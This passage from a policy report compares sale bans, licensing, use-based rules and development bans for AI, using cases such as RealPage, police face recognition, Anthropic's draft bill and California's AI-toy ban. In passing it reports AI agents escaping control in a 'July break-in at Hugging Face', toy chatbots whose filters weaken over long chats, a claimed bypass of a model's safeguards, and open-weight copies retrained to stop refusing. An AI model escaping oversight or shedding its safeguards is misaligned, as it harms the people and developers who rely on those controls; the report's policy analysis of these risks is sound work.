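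The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost much higher, at $70 a month, PYMNTS reports. It published its estimate in December 2024, while the same administration was suing RealPage. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that coordination can't raise rents much when most buildings are nearly full, because a tenant who leaves one has few others to move to. They also think that better forecasts can lower rents, since a landlord who can predict demand has less reason to hold a flat empty in the hope of a richer tenant. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

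These estimates all concern the software, and none measures the effect of a ban. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) points out that asking rents rose 16.9% in a year in San Francisco and 7.3% in New York City despite the bans. But both cities have a severe shortage of homes, and rents might have risen as fast or faster without a ban.

A proper comparison would be difficult because the software has changed in cities without bans too. RealPage's settlement with the federal government, which the Justice Department announced in November 2025, allows it to use only lease data at least twelve months old, according to Doane and colleagues. Renters' class actions against RealPage and landlords have brought settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage still sells its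 products and told ProPublica they are "fully available". A narrow definition can lead a company to remove the part of a product that causes the trouble and go on selling the rest. This may be much harder for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can simply take one ability out.

### Face recognition and the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, three large technology companies changed their policies on face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of the face-matching feature of its Rekognition service, with exceptions for groups that look for missing and trafficked people. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it, and said it had not sold them any.

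Other vendors kept selling to the police. The Japanese company NEC and the French company Idemia were already much more important suppliers than these three. Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs from the internet, publicly reaffirmed that it would sell to law enforcement. By its own count, about 2,400 American agencies used its software in early 2021 and 3,100 by the end of that year. The pauses may not have sent customers to Clearview, since its product was different and the search for the Capitol rioters also increased demand.

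Two weeks after the pauses, the public learned of the first widely reported wrongful arrest caused by a face recognition error in the United States. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, because of a false match. The system came from DataWorks Plus, a small company that packaged algorithms from NEC and Rank One, so the police could have made the same mistake even if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped selling a year earlier.

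The three policies have lasted, with qualifications. Amazon made its pause indefinite in May 2021, but the pause covers only police departments' use of one feature in criminal investigations. In January 2024, reporters found that the FBI had listed a project using Rekognition to search images and video. Microsoft extended its restriction in May 2024 by forbidding American police departments to use its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office in 2023 for a biometric system that can match faces. The company argued that the system was not mass surveillance and so did not conflict with its letter to Congress.

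Unlike a legal ban, the pauses did not bind NEC or Clearview, but they show that a police force will often have another supplier. A ban on police use of face recognition applies whichever company supplies it. San Francisco banned its city departments from using the technology in 2019, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match.

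### When a sale ban needs a ban on use

A ban on use is needed when the people who cause the harm already have the system or can get it without a seller. Large landlords can write their own pricing software, and a police force can keep an old system or borrow one from a neighbouring force. A ban on sales alone would mostly inconvenience smaller users. The case for banning use is weaker for talking toys, because few parents will build one and it would make little sense to prosecute the children who own them.

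Concentrated power is a separate reason to restrict in-house use. If a few companies could use in-house AI to drive out competitors who are not allowed to buy it, a legislature could forbid particular uses above a certain size, such as setting prices across a whole market, and require the companies to report what they use. A complete ban on in-house use would prevent more, but it would be difficult to inspect and would deprive everyone of the systems' benefits. It would also address the dangers of internal deployment at AI developers only if it covered testing, where the July break-in at Hugging Face began.

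### Benefits forgone

A sale ban also stops people from using systems that benefit them, and by 2026 researchers had measured some of these benefits. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their list of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Some of the time saved in thinking of experiments may therefore have only added to the backlog of experiments to run.

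Google sells AI, and the scientists were estimating their own savings, which people can get badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had been 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, so the result is more useful as a reason to distrust self-reports than as a guide to what AI can do now.

The medical evidence comes from simulated cases with known answers. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

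Microsoft makes the system and sells AI to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in the result, though the study appeared in *Science*. Simulated patients don't leave out symptoms or refuse tests, and a generalist would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. The study also measured diagnoses, and a correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment and the patient gets it. Multiplying 33 per 100 by the number of emergency visits in a country would therefore not measure the harm a ban would do.

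A ban should be judged by the difference between what people would have with it and without it. A university that could run a good open model might keep most of the seven hours, but it would lose more of them if the ban also covered free release. Google's own scientists would lose nothing either way. Microsoft could still open clinics and use MAI-DxO there, so the patients most likely to benefit would be those who lived near a clinic and could afford it.

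## Comparing a sale ban with licensing and rules on use

A legislature worried about an AI system has alternatives to banning its sale. It can require the developer to get approval before selling it, or allow the sale and regulate how people use it. A much lighter option is to require developers only to publish information and hire auditors.

### How a licence works

A licensing statute has to specify whether developers apply for a licence to operate, as banks do, or for approval of each system, as drug makers do for each drug. It also has to specify whether they need approval before training a system, before their own staff use it, or before the first customer does. A licence required only for supply restricts training and internal use no more than a sale ban does.

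The applicant then has to supply evidence, usually by running and paying for tests that the authority checks, but somebody has to choose the tests. In June 2026 an American executive order directed the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skill, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. Keeping a test secret makes it hard for developers to train a model to pass it, but also prevents them from knowing in advance whether the model will pass.

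Trump's AI executive order did not create a licence. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves American drugs (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access, and then release the model to "trusted partners" before everyone else (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)).

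The authority then decides, and the statute has to specify what happens if it is late. Under a true licence, the developer cannot sell the model until the authority approves it. OpenAI has proposed a weaker arrangement, in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI's staffing would limit the requirement's effectiveness. If the agency has time to test ten models and developers submit thirty, twenty could go on sale untested.

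A licence can require the developer, for example, to sell only to customers it has identified, report incidents and reapply after a major update. The authority must be able to suspend or withdraw the licence, and the developer needs a quick way to appeal. Withdrawing the licence can end access to a hosted model, but not to weights that have already been published.

The export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a licensing requirement that lacked most of these steps. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. On that account, the release date depended more on the government's security than on anything Anthropic could prove about its models. American Action Forum's *Breaking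 Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* uses the episode to argue for a clear statutory framework. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic also asked for one that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wrote that releases of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, opposes licensing because he expects "regulatory capture", in which the biggest laboratories would shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

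### Approval in stages

Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions shows how conditions can loosen as evidence comes in. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

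These sample sizes limit what the state can learn. A system that makes a serious error 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. If physicians find no serious errors in the first stage, the state can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. To show that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 involves a serious error, the physicians would need to check about 30,000 cases and find none.

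Learning from mistakes after they happen is acceptable for acne treatments, since most mistakes will be mild and a patient can stop using a cream. But a licensing office could not rely on this method for a rare and enormous harm, because the first mistake might cause it.

### A ban, a pause and then approval

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced development, and introduce licensing. Once a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and the pause had ended, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

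The pause is nearly the opposite of a sale ban. It would stop laboratory work, but nothing in Sanders and Casar's summary would take existing models off the market unless they counted as superintelligence.

The summary's definition includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the narrower phrase "surpass human intelligence". By late 2026 a lawyer could make a serious case that some models already on sale *match* people at a broad range of tasks. The choice of verb matters because the agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", presumably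 dissolution.

Casar argued that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

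In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes pauses in general, calling a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He would instead require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

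Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects this research to need many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it thinks a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's plan looks much better. A sale ban would satisfy neither, because it wouldn't limit what developers build.

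### Making the government prove its case

Under a licence, the developer has to show that its model is safe. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would instead require the government to show that a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

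The July break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have justified an order by this standard. The agents escaped, but they reached only some internal datasets and credentials.

Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) criticises the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

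Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on companies' security and on automated AI research. His most serious complaint may be that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The draft would also override some state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended going through the courts as a guard against abuse of "substantial" power, and compared it to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. He agreed that the legal standard must not be so high that "the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a workplace accident does limited harm, while losing control of an AI may be permanent. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

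The draft is weaker than the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework suggested exploring a system that would license and rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. It also listed court enforcement as only one of several ways to restrain the agency. Cimino said the company would revise the wording on state laws. Amodei has since written that a federal bill should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

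Cimino also noted that the bill would leave the government's export controls in place. If so, officials who found the court too slow could send another letter like the one in June, so the bill's procedure would protect developers less than it appears to.

### Laws that require no approval

Three states have frontier AI laws that resemble licensing but don't require developers to get a license. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start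 of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In principle, a company could test a model, publish the finding that it is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems, and release it the next day. SB 53 does require a developer to follow the framework it writes and publishes, so a company that promised there to withhold such a model would have to do so unless it revised the framework.

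These laws harm research and competition much less than a sale ban would, and they produce information that a licensing office or someone drafting rules would need. They prevent harm only if a customer, a journalist, an insurer, the developer or someone else acts on that information.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, would go slightly further by having outside organisations audit large developers twice a year and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for the auditors, so the government would approve the auditors but would not license the models. States could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years could not regulate how developers build it (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion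 Draft* (2026)).

### Rules that follow the use

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are the most detailed example of use-based regulation. If a company uses the same language model to summarise meetings and to rank job applicants, the rules apply only to the ranking, because employment is one of the eight areas that the AI Act lists. The others include education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

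The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the system so a person can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge, and monitor the results. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a ranking tool that its provider never intended, the employer takes on the provider's duties too. A supplier of a general model therefore does not have to foresee every use.

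The provider has to comply with these rules before supplying the system, so they are not purely rules on use. In most of the listed areas, though, the provider assesses its own compliance. An AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device may need a check by a *notified body* (an independent organisation designated by a member state), which comes close to a licensing requirement for the device maker.

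The EU has postponed most of these rules. Those for the listed areas were due on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027, while those for AI in regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley. The technical standards and the notified bodies were not ready, as the independent information site euaiact.com explains. A legislature can simply require "appropriate" accuracy, but an engineer has to know what level is appropriate for a particular program, such as one that ranks nurses.

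The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early, because the exemption for older systems covers new units of the same type and model if the design stays materially the same. For example, a firm with a poor ranking tool could use the exemption by releasing the tool in November 2027.

Rules on use keep far more of the benefit than a sale ban does, but they require a great deal of supervision. A regulator can check whether a shop sells talking toy bears by visiting it, but to find out whether 10,000 employers properly oversee their ranking software, it has to inspect a good sample of them.

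### What approval did to medical devices

The best evidence on how approval affects innovation comes from medicine. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern used about three decades of American approvals of high-risk medical devices to compare the first device of each type with later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months, compared with 21 for later devices. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new type of device to market.

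Stern found that review times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from the regulator not having decided what to require. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers. This fits Sacks's worry about incumbents, though small firms may have had other reasons to hold back.

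Such delays would probably do more harm to AI than they did to heart valves. Each new frontier model is something of a pioneer, and 28 months is longer than most models stay competitive. AISI found that a leading open model trailed the best closed ones on hacking by six to seven months, slightly less than the additional 7.2 months alone. If a licensing law exempted free release, an attacker might be able to download a comparable model before the regulator had finished reviewing the commercial one.

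Requiring tests before sale delays products, but it also gives buyers evidence of what works. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town weighed these two effects in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), a study of coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a heart artery. In the period they studied, the United States required large clinical trials before sale and the EU required much less, so stents usually reached European patients earlier but with less evidence of their quality. Grennan and Town used doctors' choices in both places to model how much patients gained from early access and how much they lost when doctors had to guess at quality.

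They found that the American requirements were close to the best available balance, and that Europe would have benefited from more testing before sale. In a 2015 version of the paper, they estimated that good monitoring after sale could raise the total benefit by up to another 24%. The result favours licensing over both free sale and a ban, at least for stents.

Evidence from stents may not carry over to the most dangerous AI. A stent that works in a trial will work in much the same way next year, while people look for ways around a model's safeguards. A bad stent also harms the patient who has it, but a hacker could use a model to steal records from a hospital that never chose it. The hospital's losses would not show up in anyone's buying decisions.

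### How good the test has to be

A simple calculation shows how the choice between a licence and a ban depends on testing. Suppose developers want to sell 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous. Selling a safe model brings a benefit *B*, and selling a dangerous one does harm *H*. The regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

If *B* is the benefit of a safe model and *H* is the harm of a dangerous one, the yearly net benefit is 18*B* − 2*H* with no rule, 16.2*B* − 0.2*H* with a licence, and zero with a sale ban that works perfectly. The licence is better than no rule if *H* is greater than *B*, and better than the ban if *H* is less than 81 times *B*. Half of the models the regulator refuses would be safe, but the reduction in harm may justify refusing them.

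If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the licence is the best of the three only when *H* is between 1.8 and 16.2 times *B*. If one dangerous model could do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models for a licence to be better than the ban. These numbers are invented, and they leave out delay, harms in laboratories and users who would move to free copies. They still suggest that a legislature should ask for the test's error rates before it chooses a licence, though nobody has measured those rates for most AI hazards.

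### A hacking model under four rules

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and plans to sell access through an API. Security teams want it so they can repair their own systems, and criminals want it so they can break into them.

A sale ban keeps the model from both groups, although the developer may keep using it. The regulator still has to decide which models the ban covers. Nearly every good coding model can find some software flaws, so the law needs a threshold and a test of ability, much as a licence does. But the regulator does not have to judge the safeguards, which is harder.

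A licensing authority could give defenders access first. It might approve supply to a few dozen security teams, add banks and hospitals after some months without trouble, and open the model to everybody once repairs had spread. It could require identity checks and records throughout. The main weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the safeguards will hold against people who have not attacked them yet. The authority would also find it hard to approve open weights, because developers cannot enforce conditions on downloaded copies.

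A rule on use would punish people who break into computers with an AI model but leave the model on sale. Breaking into computers is already a crime almost everywhere, and the June executive order addresses enforcement against criminal uses of AI. A legislature could also require anyone who scans a system with such a model to have the owner's written permission. Honest security firms would comply, but a thief would ignore the rule, and the police might never identify one who routed the attack through several countries.

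Of the four measures, only a ban on development would address accidents like the July break-in, and only if it covered the model while it was still in the laboratory. The regulator would need to know who is training which models, and to predict a skill that may become apparent only after training. Finding a software flaw also takes much the same skill as fixing one, so the ban might stop work on most advanced coding models. Under a narrower option in Sanders and Casar's bill, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. It is doubtful that developers can remove that ability and keep the model's other abilities.

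| | Sale ban | Licence to supply | Rule on use | Development ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Paid access and products, and free copies if the text includes them | Any supply the text names, before it begins | The attack itself, wherever the model came from | Training, and so all later stages for new models |
| Research | Developers carry on, but outsiders lose access without an exemption | Developers carry on, and outsiders can get access as a condition | Little effect if testing with permission is lawful | Stops for the models covered |
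| Open release | Continues if free supply is exempt | Unlikely to win approval for the strongest models | Continues | No new models, but old copies remain |
| Cloud services | The hosted model closes to customers | The hosted model opens to customers who pass checks | The hosted model stays open | Nothing new to host |
| Products | Security tools lose the model | Approved tools keep it | Tools stay on sale | Existing tools slowly go out of date |
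| What the regulator must know | Which models have the ability | Which models have it, and whether their safeguards hold | Who attacked, and whether they had permission | Who is training what, and what it will be able to do |
| Cost of a mistake | Defenders lose a useful tool | A wrong approval arms attackers, and a wrong refusal delays defenders | The damage comes before the punishment | Much ordinary software research stops |
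| Ease of reversal | Easy to lift for hosted models, but customers may have left | Easy to suspend for hosted models, impossible for published weights | Easy to amend, but nobody can undo an attack | The law is easy to lift, but teams and lost years are hard to recover |

For this hazard, a staged licence looks best in theory because it is the only rule that treats defenders and attackers differently before an attack. It is also the hardest rule for a regulator to administer. A government that could not staff a competent office within a year might do better with a short sale ban that exempts named defenders, which would work like a crude licence requiring only one decision.

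### When each rule fits

A sale ban fits best when a product has little lawful use and the harm follows from supplying it. An app that makes fake nude images from photographs of strangers meets both conditions. The EU's ban on nudification adds a safety standard for general image generators, which have many lawful uses.

A ban on selling an AI product may be reasonable even if the product has lawful uses. A talking toy bear can tell stories and teach spelling, but children can get both elsewhere, and there is not yet an agreed test for whether such a toy is safe. The case for a ban should therefore depend on how much benefit people would lose, given the substitutes they would still have. Banning a tool that reads scans in a hospital with no radiologist would need a much stronger reason, even if the tool had only one use.

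A licence is suitable when a regulator can test a system's safety before it is supplied. Utah's acne pilot qualifies because a physician can compare the AI's choice with the right one. An open-weight model could refuse every dangerous request during the regulator's tests, but within a week of publication someone could retrain a copy to stop refusing. The test results would be accurate for the original model but would not apply to the copy. The regulator therefore has to be able to test the system in the form people will use, including any form they can easily change it into. This makes licences suitable for hosted models and finished products, but a poor fit for open weights.

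Rules on use fit when the harm depends on context. Software that ranks people can be harmless in a chess club and ruinous in a welfare office, so it makes sense to regulate the welfare office. The harm from the hacking model also depends almost entirely on context, because a security tester and a thief may type the same request, but a rule on use would do little to stop the thief. Such rules work better for an employer or a welfare office, which has an address, keeps records, and can correct a wrong decision afterwards. Where users are anonymous, or the first misuse could do a great deal of harm, the law has to act earlier, on the supplier or even the developer.

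## Enforcing a sale ban and checking whether it worked

At the start of December 2026, Amazon removed most children's AI chatbot toys from its website, a month before California's ban and nearly three months before New York's. PIRG and NBC News had tested such toys and published the results, and more than 150 organisations and experts had then written to Amazon and eBay. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon took down dozens of the toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified. A state enforcing a sale ban takes similar steps, but it can also take sellers to court if they ignore it.

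### From complaints to lawsuits

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint, which requires neither proof of a sale nor access to the model. For example, a parent can complain using a recording of an AI toy bear explaining how to light matches. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone may complain to a national authority about a prohibited practice, even if it doesn't affect them.

A test purchase can provide evidence for the complaint. The receipt proves the sale, and the tester can talk to the toy to find out whether it contains a banned chatbot. A short chat may not be enough. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, and according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the filters of two became less reliable as conversations went on. One of the two, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to find knives. A hosted model may also answer differently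 later, so the tester should record the whole conversation and its date.

Inspectors can estimate how common violations are by buying toys at random. If one listing in 20 is for a toy with an undisclosed banned chatbot, an inspector who buys 59 toys at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. At the panda's price, the 59 toys would cost about $7,100.

The authority can then ask shops and app stores to remove the product. A listing is an offer, so nobody has to prove a completed sale. Amazon acted within about ten days of the letter, much faster than most courts would. But a shop's decision covers only its own site. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that eBay had not followed and that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" at Amazon. Amazon also removed toys from Miko, although PIRG had noted improvements in the company's Miko 3.

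If a seller refuses to comply, the authority can seek a court order. In New York, the attorney general can do so before any sale, when a company is only "about to" break the toy law. Fines require better records, because someone has to count the violations or the days. The EU's rule on general image generators also requires the regulator to judge safeguards. A regulator can show with a few test prompts that a generator undresses people, but judging its safeguards will often require the provider's documents and logs, and perhaps supervised access to the model.

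Private suits tend to come last because they need an injured person as well as a banned product.

### Who brings the case

California's toy law relies on private lawsuits. The chance to recover legal fees makes small cases worth bringing, and a lawyer can use court procedures to get the company's records. But a family still has to link an injury to the toy.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), could not predict how many lawsuits the law would produce. It estimated that running a courtroom costs about $10,500 a day, so a five-day trial over the minimum damages of $1,000 would cost the public about $52,500.

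Public prosecutors may also be able to enforce the ban through California's general law on unfair competition, which lets the attorney general and district attorneys sue over unlawful business practices. Selling a banned toy would probably count as such a practice. However, the toy law does not assign them this work or fund it.

New York did the opposite. The amended bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general enforce the ban without proving that anyone suffered an injury, and gives families no right to sue. It may also have a gap, because the ban covers everyone who makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", meaning someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". A shop could argue that it provides only the toy. Naming the same people in both clauses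 would prevent this argument.

Combining public enforcement with private lawsuits seems better than relying on either alone. A public office can buy and test toys before a child gets hurt, and families can sue if the office does nothing.

### The European record

In early 2026, a year after the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement action under them. Legislators added two more prohibitions later that year, and these have applied only since 2 December.

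There are several possible reasons for the lack of cases. Authorities could not enforce the prohibitions until August 2025, and Ireland did not publish the bill that would divide up the work until February 2026. Regulators had also already acted against some of the same practices under the EU's data protection law, so they may have seen little need to use the new one. Or companies may have stopped the banned practices. A count of zero fines doesn't show which explanation is right, so authorities should also publish how many complaints they receive and how many inspections they make. A lack of fines would be better evidence that companies had stopped if authorities had made a hundred inspections than if they had made none.

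The EU leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and member states often divide it among several regulators. In France, the data protection authority, CNIL, handles five of the prohibitions, including the one on emotion recognition at work and in schools. The media regulator and the consumer protection directorate handle manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. A classroom robot that reads pupils' emotions and pressures them to keep playing might concern all three. Ireland's bill would divide the prohibitions among the central bank, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission, with a new AI office to coordinate them.

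This division gives each case to people who know the industry, and EU product safety law usually works this way. But each authority may assume that another is dealing with a complaint. One office could receive all complaints and have two weeks to assign each one to an authority.

### Starting the evaluation before the ban

An evaluation of California's toy law should begin before 1 January 2027, because some of the evidence will disappear. Shops will still have their 2026 sales records in a year, but nobody will be able to test the version of a hosted chatbot that children were talking to in December 2026. An evaluator could buy the most popular toys now and record long conversations with each, using fixed scripts.

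A survey of parents could ask how many hours a week each child talks to a toy or a chatbot app, and where the toy came from. If 4,000 parents answer and one in 20 has bought such a toy, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect if that share fell by half. Apps matter because 33% of young people already used AI companions for social interaction, according to a survey that the bill's supporters cited to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

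Multiplying the hours by the rate of harmful exchanges in the tests gives an estimate of how many harmful conversations children have. The evaluator would need a written definition of a harmful exchange, and people to score the recordings without knowing which product they came from. To study attachment, the evaluator could count how often a toy protests when a child wants to stop. PIRG found that the Miko 3 protested less often than in earlier tests.

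Injuries matter more than conversations, but they are probably too rare to measure well. Hospitals record burns but seldom record how a child learned to light a match. If advice from toys caused an average of two injuries a year statewide, about one year in seven would have none even without a ban.

The evaluator then has to compare the change in California with the change in similar states. Public Citizen's tracker of state laws, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, can help identify them. For example, chatbot bills in Missouri and New Mexico failed in 2026, while Nebraska enacted one. Maryland's toy bill also failed. No single state is much like California, so a weighted mix of states would probably work best. New York would be a useful separate comparison because its ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under, while California's also covers toys for 13- to 15-year-olds.

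Amazon's removals complicate the comparison because they apparently affected customers in every state. December 2026 is therefore a poor baseline, and the twelve months before it would be better. Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get its approval, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban applies. If Amazon sells approved toys elsewhere, the evaluation will partly compare the ban with Amazon's approval system. That might be more useful to a legislature than comparing the ban with no rules.

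California's other new laws are a bigger problem for measuring the toy ban's effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online on the day he signed the toy law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, limits how long minors may talk to chatbots. It also requires risk assessments and independent audits, and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. If the toy ban drives children to apps while SB 1119 drives them away, the two effects could cancel out in the data. Only the first half of 2027 is free of this overlap, and that period doesn't include the Christmas shopping season.

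The audits could at least supply figures on apps, as could the annual reports on crisis referrals that chatbot operators must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. The first reports will cover 2026, the last year before the ban, but the audits will start too late to cover that year.

### When sales fall but exposure does not

Suppose, with invented numbers, that California's shops sell 50,000 chatbot toys in the year before the ban and 1,000 in the year after, a fall of 98%. Children keep using many of the toys they already have, some families order from abroad, and other children switch to apps. The table shows a typical week before and after the ban.

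| Product | Harmful exchanges per 1,000 hours | Hours before | Hours after | Harmful exchanges before | Harmful exchanges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys from California shops | 2 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Toys from abroad | 4 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80 | 240 |
| Chatbot apps | 2 | 300,000 | 420,000 | 600 | 840 |
| Total | | 520,000 | 520,000 | 1,080 | 1,160 |

Children spend as many hours talking to chatbots as before, and harmful exchanges rise by 7%. Counting only sales would therefore make the ban look much more successful than it is.

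If children's use of apps also grew by a fifth in similar states with no ban, California's children would probably have spent 360,000 hours a week on apps even without the ban, and would have had 1,200 harmful exchanges in total. The ban would then have reduced harmful exchanges by about 3%. If imported toys were no worse than those from local shops, the reduction would be about 10%, so the evaluator should test imported toys too.

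### Deciding in advance

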